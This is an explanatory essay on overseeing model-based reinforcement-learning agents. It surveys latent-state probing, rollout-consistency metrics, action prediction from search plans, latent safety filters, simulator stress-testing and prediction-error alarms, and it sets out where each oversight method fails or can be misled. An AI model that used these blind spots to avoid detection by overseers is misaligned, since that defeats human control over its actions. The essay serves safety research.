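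Value-only training can leave a model's latent state unreadable, but engineers can add training objectives to make it more readable. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) reports training MuZero with a decoder on Go, Gomoku and three Atari games. The agents played slightly better than ordinary MuZero at the board games, with mixed results on Atari. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) found that penalizing MuZero for reconstructing observations badly made its model more accurate without fundamentally changing what planning contributed. Making a model more readable may therefore do little harm to performance. But a decoder trained alongside the model changes what the model learns, so these results don't show what an ordinary MuZero's latent state contains. An overseer of ordinary MuZero can still see which moves its search prefers, because the actions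 in the search keep their real meaning.

### Decoding and probing imagined futures

The simplest way to inspect DreamerV3 is to run its transition model forward and decode each predicted latent state into an image. A person can then watch the predictions as a video. The video reveals visible events such as a collision, but an image of a closed gate doesn't show whether the gate is locked. Engineers need probes to find facts that the images don't show, or to read a model that has no decoder.

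Engineers have usually had to write new inspection tools for each model design. *One Lens, Many Worlds* (Challagundla, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) presents WorldModelLens, open-source software that applies the same methods to many kinds of model. Each model has to supply four functions, which encode an observation, advance the latent state, provide a starting state and sample from a distribution over latent states. It can also declare a decoder, predictors of reward and of whether the episode continues, a policy and a value function. DreamerV3 has all five of these optional components, while TD-MPC2 lacks the decoder and the continuation predictor. Engineers can use the software to record latent states, start an imagined rollout from a chosen state, or replay an episode with some activations overwritten.

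WorldModelLens also measures surprise, the difference between the distribution over latent states that a model predicts before an observation and the one it infers afterwards. This tests the transition model against real events without labels. It can miss a failure if the model leaves damage out of both distributions, because the measured surprise will then not rise when the gate breaks.

The software is at an early stage. Challagundla and colleagues have demonstrated it only on I-JEPA, which predicts hidden parts of a still image and takes no actions. The demonstration therefore doesn't cover the methods that matter most for agents, and the list of supported designs includes neither MuZero nor LeWM. On I-JEPA, leaving the recording points in place but unused slowed each step by about 12%, while recording every activation made each step almost seven times slower.

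*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) probes two game-playing agents' simulators, IRIS and DIAMOND, which learned to simulate Breakout and Pong. IRIS divides each frame into 16 tokens and predicts the next ones with a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. DIAMOND generates the next frame with a diffusion model, which starts from noise and gradually removes it. Zhang trained linear probes on 10,000 frames per game, taking the true positions and scores from the game's memory, and measured the probes with R², the share of a quantity's variation that a probe accounts for. A perfect probe has an R² of 1, always guessing the average gives 0, and anything worse is negative.

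In Breakout, the probes recovered the ball's horizontal position with an R² of 0.85 in IRIS and 0.81 in DIAMOND, but its vertical position with only 0.58 and 0.57. In Pong, the R² for ball position was at least 0.95 in both simulators. The probes recovered the paddle's position and the score in Breakout almost perfectly, but probes on the raw pixels did too, so those two results are weak evidence of what the simulators had learned. The results for the ball are better evidence, because probes on the raw pixels predicted its position worse than guessing the average.

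These probes examined the current frame. In IRIS, probing the part that turns images into tokens already gave an R² of 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position, and the transformer raised it by only 0.02. Zhang suggests that the transformer mainly predicts how the scene changes, which a probe for one frame's contents can't fully assess. For example, a simulator could encode the ball's exact position and still predict the wrong direction after a bounce.

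### Editing a latent state

A researcher can also change a latent state and see whether the predicted future changes to match. Zhang pushed IRIS's activations along the probes' directions and found that stronger pushes changed its predictions more, with a correlation of about 0.97. But stronger pushes in almost any direction would probably do that, and Zhang didn't compare them with random pushes. Zhang also didn't check whether the predicted ball moved to where the edit should have put it, so the experiment shows that the predictions are sensitive to these directions, but not that editing the ball's position has the right consequences.

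Chen and Liu (2026), in *Compact but Moving*, followed an edit through a whole rollout. Their simulated world contains two discs that bounce off each other and the walls of a square arena. A recurrent network tracks the discs in a state of 192 numbers. In an earlier paper, Chen and Liu had found a way to change a disc's velocity inside the network:

1. They choose a new velocity for the disc.
2. A fitted formula turns the request and the current positions and velocities into four numbers.
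3. These numbers set the size of a correction along four fixed directions in the network's state.
4. They add the correction once, and the network then predicts 12 steps without any new observations.

The predicted discs followed the altered course. If we describe the system as a model-based agent, the researchers changed a belief, and the transition model computed the consequences.

In the new paper, Chen and Liu found that after a single step, only 0.8% to 13.7% of the correction still lay along the four original directions. They also calculated where the network's dynamics would carry those directions. The resulting directions contained 86.9% to 97.4% of the correction after one step and 87.8% to 98.3% after 12 steps, so it had not spread out at random. An overseer watching only the original directions would have lost track of the correction almost at once, even though the network's predictions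 still depended on it.

Chen and Liu then restarted the network from the position where their calculation placed the correction. Across nine trained networks, this typically preserved between 74% and 103% of the original edit's effect on the rest of the rollout. They found the same pattern in another type of recurrent network. The calculation treats the dynamics as approximately linear, but this approximation was often inaccurate for the full-strength edit.

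The experiment covers less than an overseer needs. The researchers compared the edited rollout with what the same network predicts when it really observes the new velocity. This shows whether an edit has the same effect as an observation, but both predictions could get the physics wrong. The network also received positions and velocities directly instead of images. No agent acted on the discs, so the results show how a changed belief affects later predictions, not what the network expects an action to cause.

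### Checking predictions against what happens

Testing a transition model requires comparing its predictions with real outcomes. In *Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models*, Peper, Mao and colleagues (2025) include this comparison in their definition of interpretability. They require a function that turns latent states into physical quantities, and latent dynamics that change those quantities as real physics would. Engineers could then debug the model by checking it against physics.

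Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider turned a similar idea into a measurement. Let f be the true transition function, f̂ the learned one, and r(s) the latent state that the agent's encoder produces when the world is in state s. They call a model *faithful* if it meets two conditions:

- f̂(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a)) for every state s and action a.
- r gives different latent states for different true states.

In the robot and gate example, the first condition says that two ways of computing the latent state after a push should give the same result. The robot can push the gate and encode what it then sees, or it can encode the scene before the push and use its transition model to predict the next latent state. The second condition rules out a model that meets the first by ignoring part of the world, for example by giving open and broken gates the same latent state.

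Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider measure the first condition with *latent rollout consistency*, or LRC. They start a rollout from an encoded observation, feed in the actions that were really taken, and after H steps compare the predicted latent state ẑ with the encoded one z. The score is an R², which over many episodes comes to

LRC(H) = 1 − Σ‖z − ẑ‖² / Σ‖z − z̄‖²

where z̄ is the average encoded latent state at that step. For example, suppose the latent state is a single number, its actual values in three episodes are 2, 4 and 6, and the model predicted 3, 4 and 5. The squared errors add up to 2 and the squared distances from the average add up to 8, so LRC is 1 − 2/8 = 75%. Calculating it requires only observations and actions, so an engineer could use it where nobody knows the true state. For the second condition they train probes to recover positions and velocities, which does require labels.

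They tested DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM on three simple tasks: swinging up a pendulum, swinging up a pole on a moving cart (CartPole) and reaching a target with a two-jointed arm (Reacher). They trained each model on true physical states and separately on images, using four random seeds for each combination of model, task and input, for a total of 72 trained models. The test data for each task was 1,000 episodes of 100 steps with random actions.

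DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 often earned high rewards even though their rollouts became inaccurate within a few steps. The models trained on images did worst, and their longer rollouts were little more accurate than predicting that nothing would change. The table shows some of the CartPole results. Velocity error is the probe's error as a percentage of the error of a control probe trained on shuffled labels.

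| What the model receives | Model | Velocity error | LRC, 10 steps | LRC, 30 steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True state | DreamerV3 | 2.28% | 95.2% | 81.9% | 871 |
| True state | TD-MPC2 | 1.18% | 97.4% | 83.4% | 878 |
| True state | LeWM | 0.73% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 757 |
| One image and the true velocities | TD-MPC2 | 1.81% | 79.5% | 5.0% | 865 |
| One image and the true velocities | LeWM | 1.28% | 99.3% | 94.4% | 195 |

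Given one image and the true velocities, TD-MPC2 earned almost as much reward as it did when given the true state, but its 30-step predictions were nearly useless. A probe could still read the velocities from its latent state with very little error, so an overseer who relied on the probe and the reward would not have noticed that the predictions were poor.

LeWM had the opposite result. Its 30-step predictions were good, but it rarely managed to swing up the pole. Thirty steps cover only about 0.6 seconds, which is less time than the swing-up takes. LeWM has no value function to estimate what happens after a rollout ends, so its planner depends on the rollout itself. TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 have policy and value networks, which may contain enough information about the future to compensate for a poor transition model.

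The test may make TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 look worse than they are in normal use. Both learned from their own attempts at the task but were tested on predicting the results of random actions, while half of LeWM's training data came from the same kind of random behaviour. The results of He et al. on MuZero suggest that the rollouts would be more accurate along the agents' usual paths. Random actions are still a reasonable choice for a safety test, because accidents often begin in unfamiliar situations.

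### Separating bad predictions from bad encoding

A low LRC score can come from the transition model, the encoder or both. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider separated these causes in their CartPole experiment that used the true physics, where they could damage one part at a time.

Adding noise only to the transitions made LRC fall along with the reward, while probes kept the perfect score that the exact encoding guaranteed. When the test was repeated with the state scrambled by a reversible function, linear probes did badly even before any noise was added, but nonlinear probes could undo the scrambling and kept a perfect score. Again, only LRC tracked the falling reward. The trained TD-MPC2 in the table is a less artificial example of accurate state readings alongside bad predictions.

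Finally, they kept the transitions exact and added noise to the encoder. LRC collapsed because small errors in the starting state grew over the rollout, but probes still worked well and the reward could stay high. An engineer who looked only at LRC might have tried to repair the transition model, which had no errors.

Some of the trained models' difficulty came from velocity, which a single image doesn't show. Probes recovered positions with errors of 0% to 7% of the control, but velocities with errors of 3% to 22%. Supplying the true velocities greatly improved the 10-step rollouts of TD-MPC2 and LeWM, but not those of DreamerV3. The remaining difficulty seems to come partly from having to untangle the observations. When the researchers scrambled LeWM's state inputs with reversible functions, the model could solve the task with one layer of scrambling but not with two, even though the scrambling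 removed no information.

### Can a model learn faithful dynamics?

The reply came partly from the same researchers. Schmidt, Gonzalez Laiz and colleagues (2026), in *world2vec*, describe a model that learns accurate latent dynamics from images and actions without any reward. It differs from LeWM in two main ways. Its dynamics network predicts how fast the latent state is changing, and the model then adds that change to the current state:

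ẑₜ₊₁ = zₜ + Δt · f̂(zₜ, aₜ)

It also trains on rollouts of 10 to 40 steps instead of single steps, which penalises small errors that build up. One version prevents collapse with LeWM's Gaussian penalty. The other uses contrastive learning, which rewards a prediction for being closer to the true future than to other latent states.

The table gives the results from images. LRC is measured one second ahead and averaged over the three tasks. Retrieval is how often the prediction picked out the true future from 512 decoys, which a collapsed model can't do.

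| Model | LRC | Retrieval | Pendulum reward | Reacher reward | CartPole reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 52.3% | 52.7% | 668 | 792 | 899 |
| TD-MPC2 | 15.5% | 12.1% | 911 | 744 | 894 |
| LeWM | 0.0% | 1.7% | 5 | 69 | 171 |
| world2vec, contrastive | 97.7% | 70.7% | 826 | 895 | 232 |
| world2vec, Gaussian penalty | 96.1% | 67.9% | 434 | 570 | 221 |

Lengthening the training rollouts from one step to 40 raised the contrastive version's LRC on CartPole from 0% to 95.2%. A variant that predicted the next latent state directly, instead of its rate of change, still averaged 95.1% at its best size. This suggests that latent models don't inevitably have poor rollouts. The models in the earlier tests may have had poor rollouts largely because they weren't trained to produce better ones.

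The comparison favours world2vec because it was trained and tested on the same kind of random behaviour, while DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 again learned from their own attempts. LeWM's score of zero also depends on the conditions, since it did much better over shorter periods in the earlier experiments. World2vec did not solve CartPole from images.

The CartPole results also show why LRC should be used with a second test. The version with the Gaussian penalty reached an LRC of 88.9%, but nonlinear probes recovered the physical state with an R² of only 38.9%. The model predicted its own latent state well even though much of the physical state was missing from that latent state or very hard to extract. Probes did better on the contrastive version, with an R² of 79.8%.

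Schmidt and colleagues tried to recover the transition model as equations. They replaced the dynamics network with a weighted sum of simple terms, such as products of latent variables, and trained it on 71 chaotic systems. For the system they show, this produced a short set of equations that a person can compare with the true ones. This allows a very thorough inspection, but the systems involved no actions, and the researchers needed the true states to translate the equations into physical variables.

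### How far results from simple tasks carry

The pendulum, the cart and the arm are deterministic, and three to six numbers describe the state of each. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider present their results as counterexamples, not as evidence that every latent model fails in the same way. If high reward and readable states can coexist with bad predictions for a pole on a cart, they don't prove that a warehouse robot's predictions are good. But world2vec's success in learning the dynamics of a pendulum is only weak evidence that the same method would work among people, soft objects and chance events.

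Unlike the simple tasks, larger systems can also have rare failures that an average score hides. In CartPole, prediction errors were largest at high speeds, where the system changes fastest. If a robot's model were accurate except when a gate was about to break, and gates seldom broke in the test data, its LRC could still be close to 100%.

LRC also compares latent states within the model's own representation. To find out whether a robot's model predicts damage, engineers would need to apply a probe for damage to both predicted and observed latent states. They could then compare the predicted damage with what happened. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider did this for the pole's angle, and the predicted angle drifted away from the real one within 30 steps in all three models trained on images.

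Predictions are hardest to test when the action is too dangerous to try, such as one that would wreck a factory, because someone has to take the action to compare the prediction with reality. Engineers can test a robot in a simulator or on a cheap replica instead, but passing only shows that the robot's predictions agree with the substitute.

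## Can an agent's imagined futures be used to predict or stop its actions?

If an agent searches through possible futures before it acts, an overseer who reads the search can often tell what the agent will do over the next few steps. If the agent acts without searching, the overseer may have to run a copy of it in a simulator instead. Engineers have used both kinds of prediction to stop robots from spilling or toppling things. Neither helps with a harm that the predicting model has never learned about.

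### Predicting the next five moves

*Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) compares four agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. MuZero uses a fixed procedure to search with a learned transition model. Thinker also has a learned transition model, but learns how to use it. DRC has no transition model, yet it plays better when it gets more time to compute, which suggests that it plans in some way. IMPALA also has no transition model, and it shows no sign of planning.

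The researchers trained a separate network, the predictor, to forecast the agent's next five actions and whether the agent would step on a particular square within five moves. They chose an empty square at random and painted it blue, which made no difference to the game.

The predictor always received the current position and action. In some versions it also received part of the agent's inner state, which was the rollout its search had visited most often for MuZero, all the rollouts and a summary of the search for Thinker, and activations for DRC and IMPALA. The researchers trained the predictor on up to 50,000 moves and tested it on 10,000 others. They counted an action prediction as correct only if all five actions were right.

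For MuZero, access to the plan raised the accuracy of predicting its actions from 40% to 87%. Thinker's plans helped about as much. MuZero searches again after every move and may change its plan, so even a perfect reading of its current plan would not always predict its actions correctly.

Activations from DRC and IMPALA improved action prediction only moderately. DRC's activations may contain a plan, or they may just describe the position in a form easier for the predictor to learn from. The second explanation probably accounts for some of the improvement, since IMPALA's activations helped too.

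The activations did not help predict whether DRC or IMPALA would step on the blue square. The square had no effect on the reward, so training put little pressure on these agents to represent it. When the researchers also gave the predictor IMPALA's earlier layers, event prediction improved slightly, probably because those layers still recorded the colour.

MuZero and Thinker did much better on the blue square, but the researchers had replaced MuZero's usual transition model with Thinker's and trained both agents' models to predict the whole board. An ordinary MuZero, which doesn't have to predict the board, might have left the square out. The researchers didn't have to specify in advance that the blue square would matter, which is encouraging for an overseer who can't list every possible side effect.

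Chung and colleagues also trained a simulator alongside each DRC and IMPALA agent, but the agents never used it. They ran the agent's policy in the simulator for five steps and gave the rollout to the predictor. This predicted both actions and events better than reading the plans of MuZero and Thinker did. The simulator was almost perfect and the agents always took their most probable action, so the simulated moves were nearly the same as the real ones. The researchers did not simulate MuZero or Thinker, so they never compared the two methods on the same agent.

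### When the predictions are wrong

The researchers then made accurate prediction harder in three ways. They shrank the network that predicted the board, randomly replaced a quarter of the agent's actions with doing nothing, or showed the player's character up to one step from its true position. With the smaller network, the predicted player pushed a box through a wall and the blue square vanished. In the other two conditions, the player faded or disappeared from the predicted images.

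Predictions of an agent's actions generally lost less accuracy when based on its plans than when based on simulation. MuZero's search can still find sensible moves when the predicted boards are wrong, as long as the predicted rewards and values are about right. A simulated agent has to react to the faulty boards, which may be unlike anything it saw in training.

For the blue square, neither method was consistently more robust. Knowing which moves an agent will make doesn't help much if the model is wrong about where those moves lead. The researchers trained only one agent of each type for each of these conditions, so some of the differences may come from the individual agents.

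The experiment used only one game. Chung and colleagues warned that simulation might not suit a self-driving car, because the simulator would have to predict camera images. Such simulators have since become good enough to test robots in, as described below.

### Does the agent act on what it imagines?

MuZero's rollouts are informative about its moves because its search determines them, whereas DreamerV3's trained policy acts without searching. Engineers usually discard the world model once training is over (Domberg and Schildbach, 2025, *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*).

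DreamerV3 still needs one part of its transition model, a recurrent network that combines the previous latent state with the last action to keep track of the present. The policy reads the result, so it depends on this network for its belief, but it doesn't compare the predicted effects of different actions.

Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDreamer*, built both kinds of agent from the same parts. Their transition model predicts a cost as well as a reward, where the cost measures dangerous events such as collisions. The version that searches before each action works as follows:

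1. It samples many action sequences, some at random and some from a policy trained only to earn reward.
2. It rolls out each sequence and estimates the total reward and cost.
3. If enough sequences stay below a cost limit, it keeps those with the highest reward. Otherwise, it keeps those with the lowest cost.
4. It samples new sequences similar to the ones it kept, repeats the process several times, and carries out the first action of a sequence drawn from the final round.

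An overseer can read the predicted cost before the agent moves. The third step is also a useful warning, because the agent acts even when it has found no sequence below the limit. An overseer could make it stop and ask for help instead.

The other version does this during training. It generates imagined 15-step rollouts and adjusts the policy to raise reward and lower cost, putting more weight on cost while it is above the limit. The trained policy then acts directly, which is much faster.

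On five navigation tasks with camera images, this second version earned about as much reward as earlier safe model-based agents such as LAMBDA, with 94.3% lower safety penalties. The searching version earned more reward in a task with moving obstacles, perhaps because it could predict their movements as it went. The directly acting version was better at pushing a box, because the robot had to wedge its head into a gap and a short search rarely found that trick.

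A third version combines search with the adjustable weight on cost. *FOSP* (2024), which uses SafeDreamer as a baseline, describes the version that acts directly as the best of the three. Engineers may therefore have good reason to choose an agent whose decisions are harder to read.

Some agents can decide when to run a simulator. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) studies when they do so and how they use the predictions. An overseer would have to check whether such an agent ran the simulator and whether the prediction affected its actions.

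### Stopping an action before the damage is visible

A safety filter is a program that checks each action an agent proposes and replaces those that look dangerous. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) describes one that works on latent states. People label images that show a failure, such as sweets lying on a table. A classifier ℓ(z) then learns to give negative numbers to latent states in which the failure has happened and positive numbers to the rest.

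By the time the classifier sees a spill, it is too late to prevent it. The filter therefore also estimates a safety value V:

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), maxₐ V(ẑ′) }

Here ẑ′ is the latent state that the transition model predicts after action a. If V(z) is negative, the robot has either failed already or will fail whatever it does. Suppose an open bag is tipping but nothing has fallen out, so ℓ(z) is 0.6. If the robot has only two possible actions, and they lead to states with values of −0.3 and −0.1, then V(z) is −0.1 and a spill is unavoidable, although it isn't visible on camera yet.

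The filter predicts the next latent state for each proposed action. If that state's value, V, is above a small threshold, the robot takes the action. Otherwise, the filter substitutes an action from a second policy trained to keep V as high as possible. A neural network learns to approximate V from imagined rollouts.

In one test, a simulated arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling them. A DreamerV3 agent trained with a penalty for toppling still knocked over a red block in 36% of 50 trials. The researchers then added the filter, which used the agent's own transition model with its weights frozen. Failures fell to 20%, and successful lifts rose from 64% to 80%. In one recorded sequence, the filter predicted at step 14 that the blocks would fall, while the classifier detected the failure only at step 28.

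The agent's transition model could therefore predict topplings that its policy failed to avoid. It may have predicted them better than an ordinary DreamerV3 agent's model would, because the researchers trained it together with the failure classifier and took a tenth of its training data from human demonstrations, some of which were unsafe.

Nakamura and colleagues also tested a real robot arm that lifted an open bag of Skittles. Its policy imitated human demonstrations and had no transition model, so they trained a separate one on 1,300 recordings, including 150 in which a person spilled the sweets. A policy trained on bad demonstrations spilled some in 73.4% of 15 attempts. With the filter, this fell to 26.4%, and three of the four remaining spills were of a single sweet. A policy trained on good demonstrations spilled one sweet in total with or without the filter, so the filter didn't hinder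 it.

The filter still worked with Skittles bags of other colours and with a black cloth on the table. It failed with two kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. The researchers suspect that the encoder encoded the new bags as similar to the old ones, but the transition model had not learned how stiff bags move. If so, an overseer who read only the encoder's output would not have found the problem.

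Missing knowledge can also make a filter too cautious. In a simulated driving task, researchers trained the transition model only on driving straight and turning left. The filter then treated situations as inescapable if the car could escape only by turning right.

A filter that switches abruptly between the agent's actions and its own can interrupt a task. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, 2025) describes a filter that adjusts actions smoothly, which doubled the task completion rate compared with switching. *AnySafe* (2025) addresses the need to train a new filter for each kind of failure by letting the user specify what to avoid with an image, supplied while the robot is running.

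### Describing imagined outcomes in words

Whether an outcome is bad can depend on the instructions. A robot should normally pick up a cup by its handle, but not if the handle is covered in oil. In *From Foresight to Forethought*, Wu, Tian and colleagues (2025) used a vision-language model, which processes both images and text, to judge a robot arm's plans in this way.

FOREWARN samples 100 plans from the robot's policy and groups them into six. A separate transition model based on DreamerV3 predicts the latent states that would follow from each. A vision-language model, fine-tuned to read these latent states, describes each outcome in a sentence and then picks the plan that best fits the instruction.

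The table shows how often the robot succeeded in picking up a cup, picking up a bag of crisps, and putting a fork in a bowl. The new instructions changed which way of doing the task was best.

| Method | Cup | Bag | Fork | Cup, new instruction | Bag, new instruction | Fork, new instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 30% | 20% | 10% | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| FOREWARN | 80% | 70% | 70% | 80% | 70% | 60% |
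| Success classifier on predicted latent states | 80% | 70% | 70% | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| Vision-language model without a transition model | 40% | 20% | 20% | 30% | 50% | 20% |

The classifier matched FOREWARN on the original instructions but failed on the new ones, presumably because it kept choosing plans that suited the old ones. The vision-language model without a transition model had to infer the results from the list of arm movements, and its choices were little better than the policy's own.

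For the cup and the bag, FOREWARN described the outcome correctly 82% of the time. Its accuracy was only 85% when it received latent states from what really happened, so most of its errors came from the description, not the prediction. The researchers also decoded the predictions into images and asked GPT-4o to describe them. Its descriptions were correct 35% of the time, and only 52% of the time with real images. Newer models may do better, but a video of an imagined future can be hard to judge.

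FOREWARN has to pick one of its six plans, so it would need an extra rule to reject them all. It takes 3.7 seconds to choose a plan, while the Skittles filter checked 15 actions per second. It also evaluates only the most likely outcome of each plan, so it can miss a harm that is unlikely but serious.

### Finding unlikely harms

Running more rollouts helps, but not always enough. If an action has a 2% chance of causing a spill, ten independent rollouts from a perfect simulator will include a spill only about 18% of the time. *STRESSDREAM* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) instead makes the simulator search for the spill.

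Their method works with diffusion-based video simulators. For a given scene and set of actions, the random noise that such a simulator starts from completely determines what happens in the video. The user describes an event, such as coffee beans spilling, and a vision-language model estimates whether the video shows it. The method then adjusts the noise to increase

log p(yes) − log p(no)

where the probabilities are the model's answers to whether the event occurs. Unusual noise can produce impossible videos, so a second term keeps the noise statistically similar to the random noise used in training.

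In tests on driving and robot manipulation, the method raised the share of failures detected from 54% to 94%. The researchers also used it to favour actions that were safe even in the bad futures, which raised a robot policy's success rate from 39% to 71%.

The share of failures detected doesn't measure false alarms. A video found this way shows only that a harm is possible in the simulator, not how probable it is.

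### Alarms for failed predictions

An overseer can also compare an agent's predictions with what actually happens. Domberg and Schildbach kept DreamerV3's model running after training and had it predict the next 16 steps at every moment. They then calculated the average difference between the predicted and actual observations. A large difference suggests that the agent is in a situation its policy was not trained for, so the overseer could trigger an emergency stop.

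In one simulation, a walking figure fell over after the researchers increased gravity by 50%, and the prediction error rose with each fall. They also flew a real 600-gram quadcopter around a square and hit it with a broomstick. The error rose clearly when the quadcopter was hit and returned to normal once it recovered.

Choosing a threshold for the alarm is harder. In another simulation, a robot arm picked up a ball and held it in place. The researchers then tripled the gear ratio of its elbow to imitate a fault, and the error rose from about 0.4 to 1.0. But the error had already reached about 1.5 while the healthy arm was picking up the ball, so any fixed threshold low enough to catch the fault would have caused a false alarm then. The error in the predicted reward also rose sharply after the fault, so an alarm that combined the two errors might work better.

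These alarms detect prediction errors, so they miss harms that the model predicts correctly. If a robot's transition model predicts that pushing a gate will break it, and the gate breaks, the alarm does not go off. A safety filter could catch this case because it acts on harms that the model predicts. The alarm could reveal harms the model did not predict, but only after they had begun.

### The agent's model and the overseer's simulator

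The filter for the blocks used the agent's own transition model, while the one for the Skittles used a model that the researchers had trained separately. Either can prevent an accident. An overseer can learn what the agent foresees by inspecting the agent's own model, if the agent uses it to choose actions, while a separate model, if accurate, shows what is likely to happen.

A simulator can also follow an agent through a long task. In *Ctrl-World* (2025), a robot's policy proposes a short series of actions and the simulator predicts what each camera will show. The policy then uses the predicted images to propose its next actions, so the whole task can be simulated without the robot moving.

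Suppose an overseer has both models and wants to know whether a robot's next push will break a gate. The table assumes the robot chooses its actions by searching with its own model.

| Agent's model | Overseer's simulator | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts damage | Predicts damage | The agent foresees the harm and is going ahead anyway |
| Predicts no damage | Predicts damage | The agent is about to cause an accident |
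| Predicts damage | Predicts no damage | The agent is wrong about the danger, but is willing to cause the damage it expects |
| Predicts no damage | Predicts no damage | The push is safe, or both models are wrong |

The overseer should stop the push in the first two cases, but the remedies differ. An agent that foresees the damage needs a different reward or a constraint on its plans, while one that doesn't foresee it needs better information about gates. The third case is easy to miss because nothing breaks, but it is still a reason not to trust the agent with another gate. Foreseeing damage doesn't prove that the agent wants it.

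When the agent's model and the simulator make different predictions, the overseer can run both from the same state to see why. If the predictions then match, the agent had a false belief about the present, such as whether the gate was locked. If the predictions still don't match, the two transition models differ, as with the robot in the first section whose model never lets a locked gate break. The error may be in the simulator, so the overseer would need to test it against real gates. The overseer also needs a way to translate the agent's latent states into the simulator's terms.

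For an agent like DreamerV3, the comparison is weaker evidence about the agent, because its transition model's predictions of damage may not affect its policy.

Agreement is also weak evidence if both models learned from the same recordings. Two models trained only on soft bags could both wrongly predict that a stiff bag won't spill.

### How small can a simulator be?

A detailed simulator takes a lot of computing power to run, which limits how many situations an overseer can test. *AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) works out mathematically how far a simulator can be simplified without the agent being able to tell.

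An agent interacts with the world only through its actions and what it receives in return, such as observations and rewards. No agent, however intelligent, can therefore distinguish the real world from a simulator that gives the right probabilities for every sequence of actions and outcomes. Many simulators meet this condition, and the overseer can choose among them.

The simplest way to shrink a simulator is to merge states that behave identically from the agent's point of view. If a robot can't see colour, the simulator doesn't need separate states for a red gate and a blue gate. But merging may leave some redundancy. Suppose the futures that can follow from one state are exactly a fifty-fifty mixture of those from two others. No two of the three states behave identically, so merging removes none of them, even though the simulator could do without the first.

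Rosas and colleagues show that a more general method can always remove such redundancy, but it may have to give some hidden states negative probabilities. The smaller simulator still gives correct probabilities for everything the agent observes. But events can't occur with negative frequency, so an overseer can't sample a history of the hidden states to see what led to those observations. The most efficient simulator may therefore be almost impossible to interpret.

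Even ordinary merging can remove information an overseer cares about. Suppose a robot knocks over a vase behind it, never sees the vase, and loses no reward. A broken vase and an intact one then lead to the same observations and rewards whatever the robot does next, so the simulator can merge them. The simulator would still test the robot's behavior perfectly, but it would not show the damage. The overseer can prevent this by requiring the simulator to predict damage too, which may make the simulator larger.

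Another design, the ε-transducer, is easier to interpret. It groups all past sequences of actions and outcomes that lead to the same predictions about the future. Rosas and colleagues prove that it is the smallest simulator whose state contains only information from the past. It represents everything the agent could learn from its own experience that would help predict its future observations. After an accident, an overseer could use it to check whether the agent had enough information to foresee what happened, which is different from whether it did foresee it.

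The overseer might also want to run a simulator backwards from a bad outcome to find its cause. This works only if earlier actions give no further information about the previous state once the latest action and the resulting state are known. Suppose a robot has just performed the action "close the gate", and the gate is now closed. Whether the gate was already closed depends on what the robot did earlier, so the latest action and the current state are not enough to work it out. For simulators that can't be run backwards, Rosas and colleagues propose calculating beliefs about the starting state from everything that happened afterwards, though these beliefs can't always serve as a simulator.

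## What can be inspected when an agent has no separate transition model?

A model-free agent has no separate component that an engineer can query for predictions. But if the agent can pursue many different goals, an overseer can use its choices between them to infer a transition model of its environment. This model describes predictions that would explain the agent's behaviour, but the agent does not necessarily compute them. An overseer can also look inside the network for the computation that predicts where a move will lead, though researchers have so far found this only in small game-playing agents.

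### What the theorem assumes

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent is good enough at a wide enough range of goals, its environment's transition probabilities can be worked out from its policy alone, to within a known error. The proof makes no assumption about how the agent was built or trained.

It assumes a simple environment with finitely many states, where the agent can see which state it is in, the transition probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A basic goal is to reach some state or take some action now, at the next step, or eventually. Basic goals can be combined into sequences, and a goal can offer a choice between sequences. The goal's *depth*, n, is the number of basic goals in its longest sequence. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through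 a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The better choice depends on how likely each is to work, so the robot's choice is evidence about those probabilities.

A failure rate δ measures the agent's competence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible policy. An optimal agent has δ = 0, and one that succeeds only a tenth as often as it could has δ = 0.9. The agent must also be deterministic, meaning that it always makes the same choice in the same situation.

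### Extracting one probability

Suppose that pushing a locked gate breaks it with probability 0.4, and that the robot can repair and relock the gate afterwards. An overseer gives the robot a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- Turn left, then push the locked gate ten times and break it at most k times.
- Turn right, then push the locked gate ten times and break it more than k times.

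The turn only shows which alternative the robot has chosen and doesn't affect the gate. The overseer raises k and records the first action each time.

| k | Chance of at most k breakages | Chance of more than k breakages | A perfect agent's first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.167 | 0.833 | Right |
| 3 | 0.382 | 0.618 | Right |
| 4 | 0.633 | 0.367 | Left |
| 5 | 0.834 | 0.166 | Left |

The robot switches at k = 4. The procedure subtracts a half and divides by the number of pushes, which gives an estimate of 3.5/10 = 0.35. With 100 pushes, the robot switches at k = 40 and the estimate is 0.395. The overseer needs only the first action, so they can query a copy of the policy this way without breaking any gates.

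A less competent agent may switch too early or too late. If δ is 0.45, the agent can choose the worse alternative whenever its chance of success is at least 55% of the better one's. It might then switch at k = 3, 4 or 5, so the estimate could be 0.25, 0.35 or 0.45. If p is the true probability and p̂ the estimate, the theorem limits the error to

|p̂ − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Ten pushes require a depth of 21, because each push adds two basic goals and the turn adds one. At that depth, the largest possible error for a perfect agent and p = 0.4 is 0.155. An agent with δ = 0.9 has the same limit if it can handle goals with 100 pushes. An agent that usually fails can therefore still reveal an accurate model if it keeps its failure rate below 1 on very long tasks.

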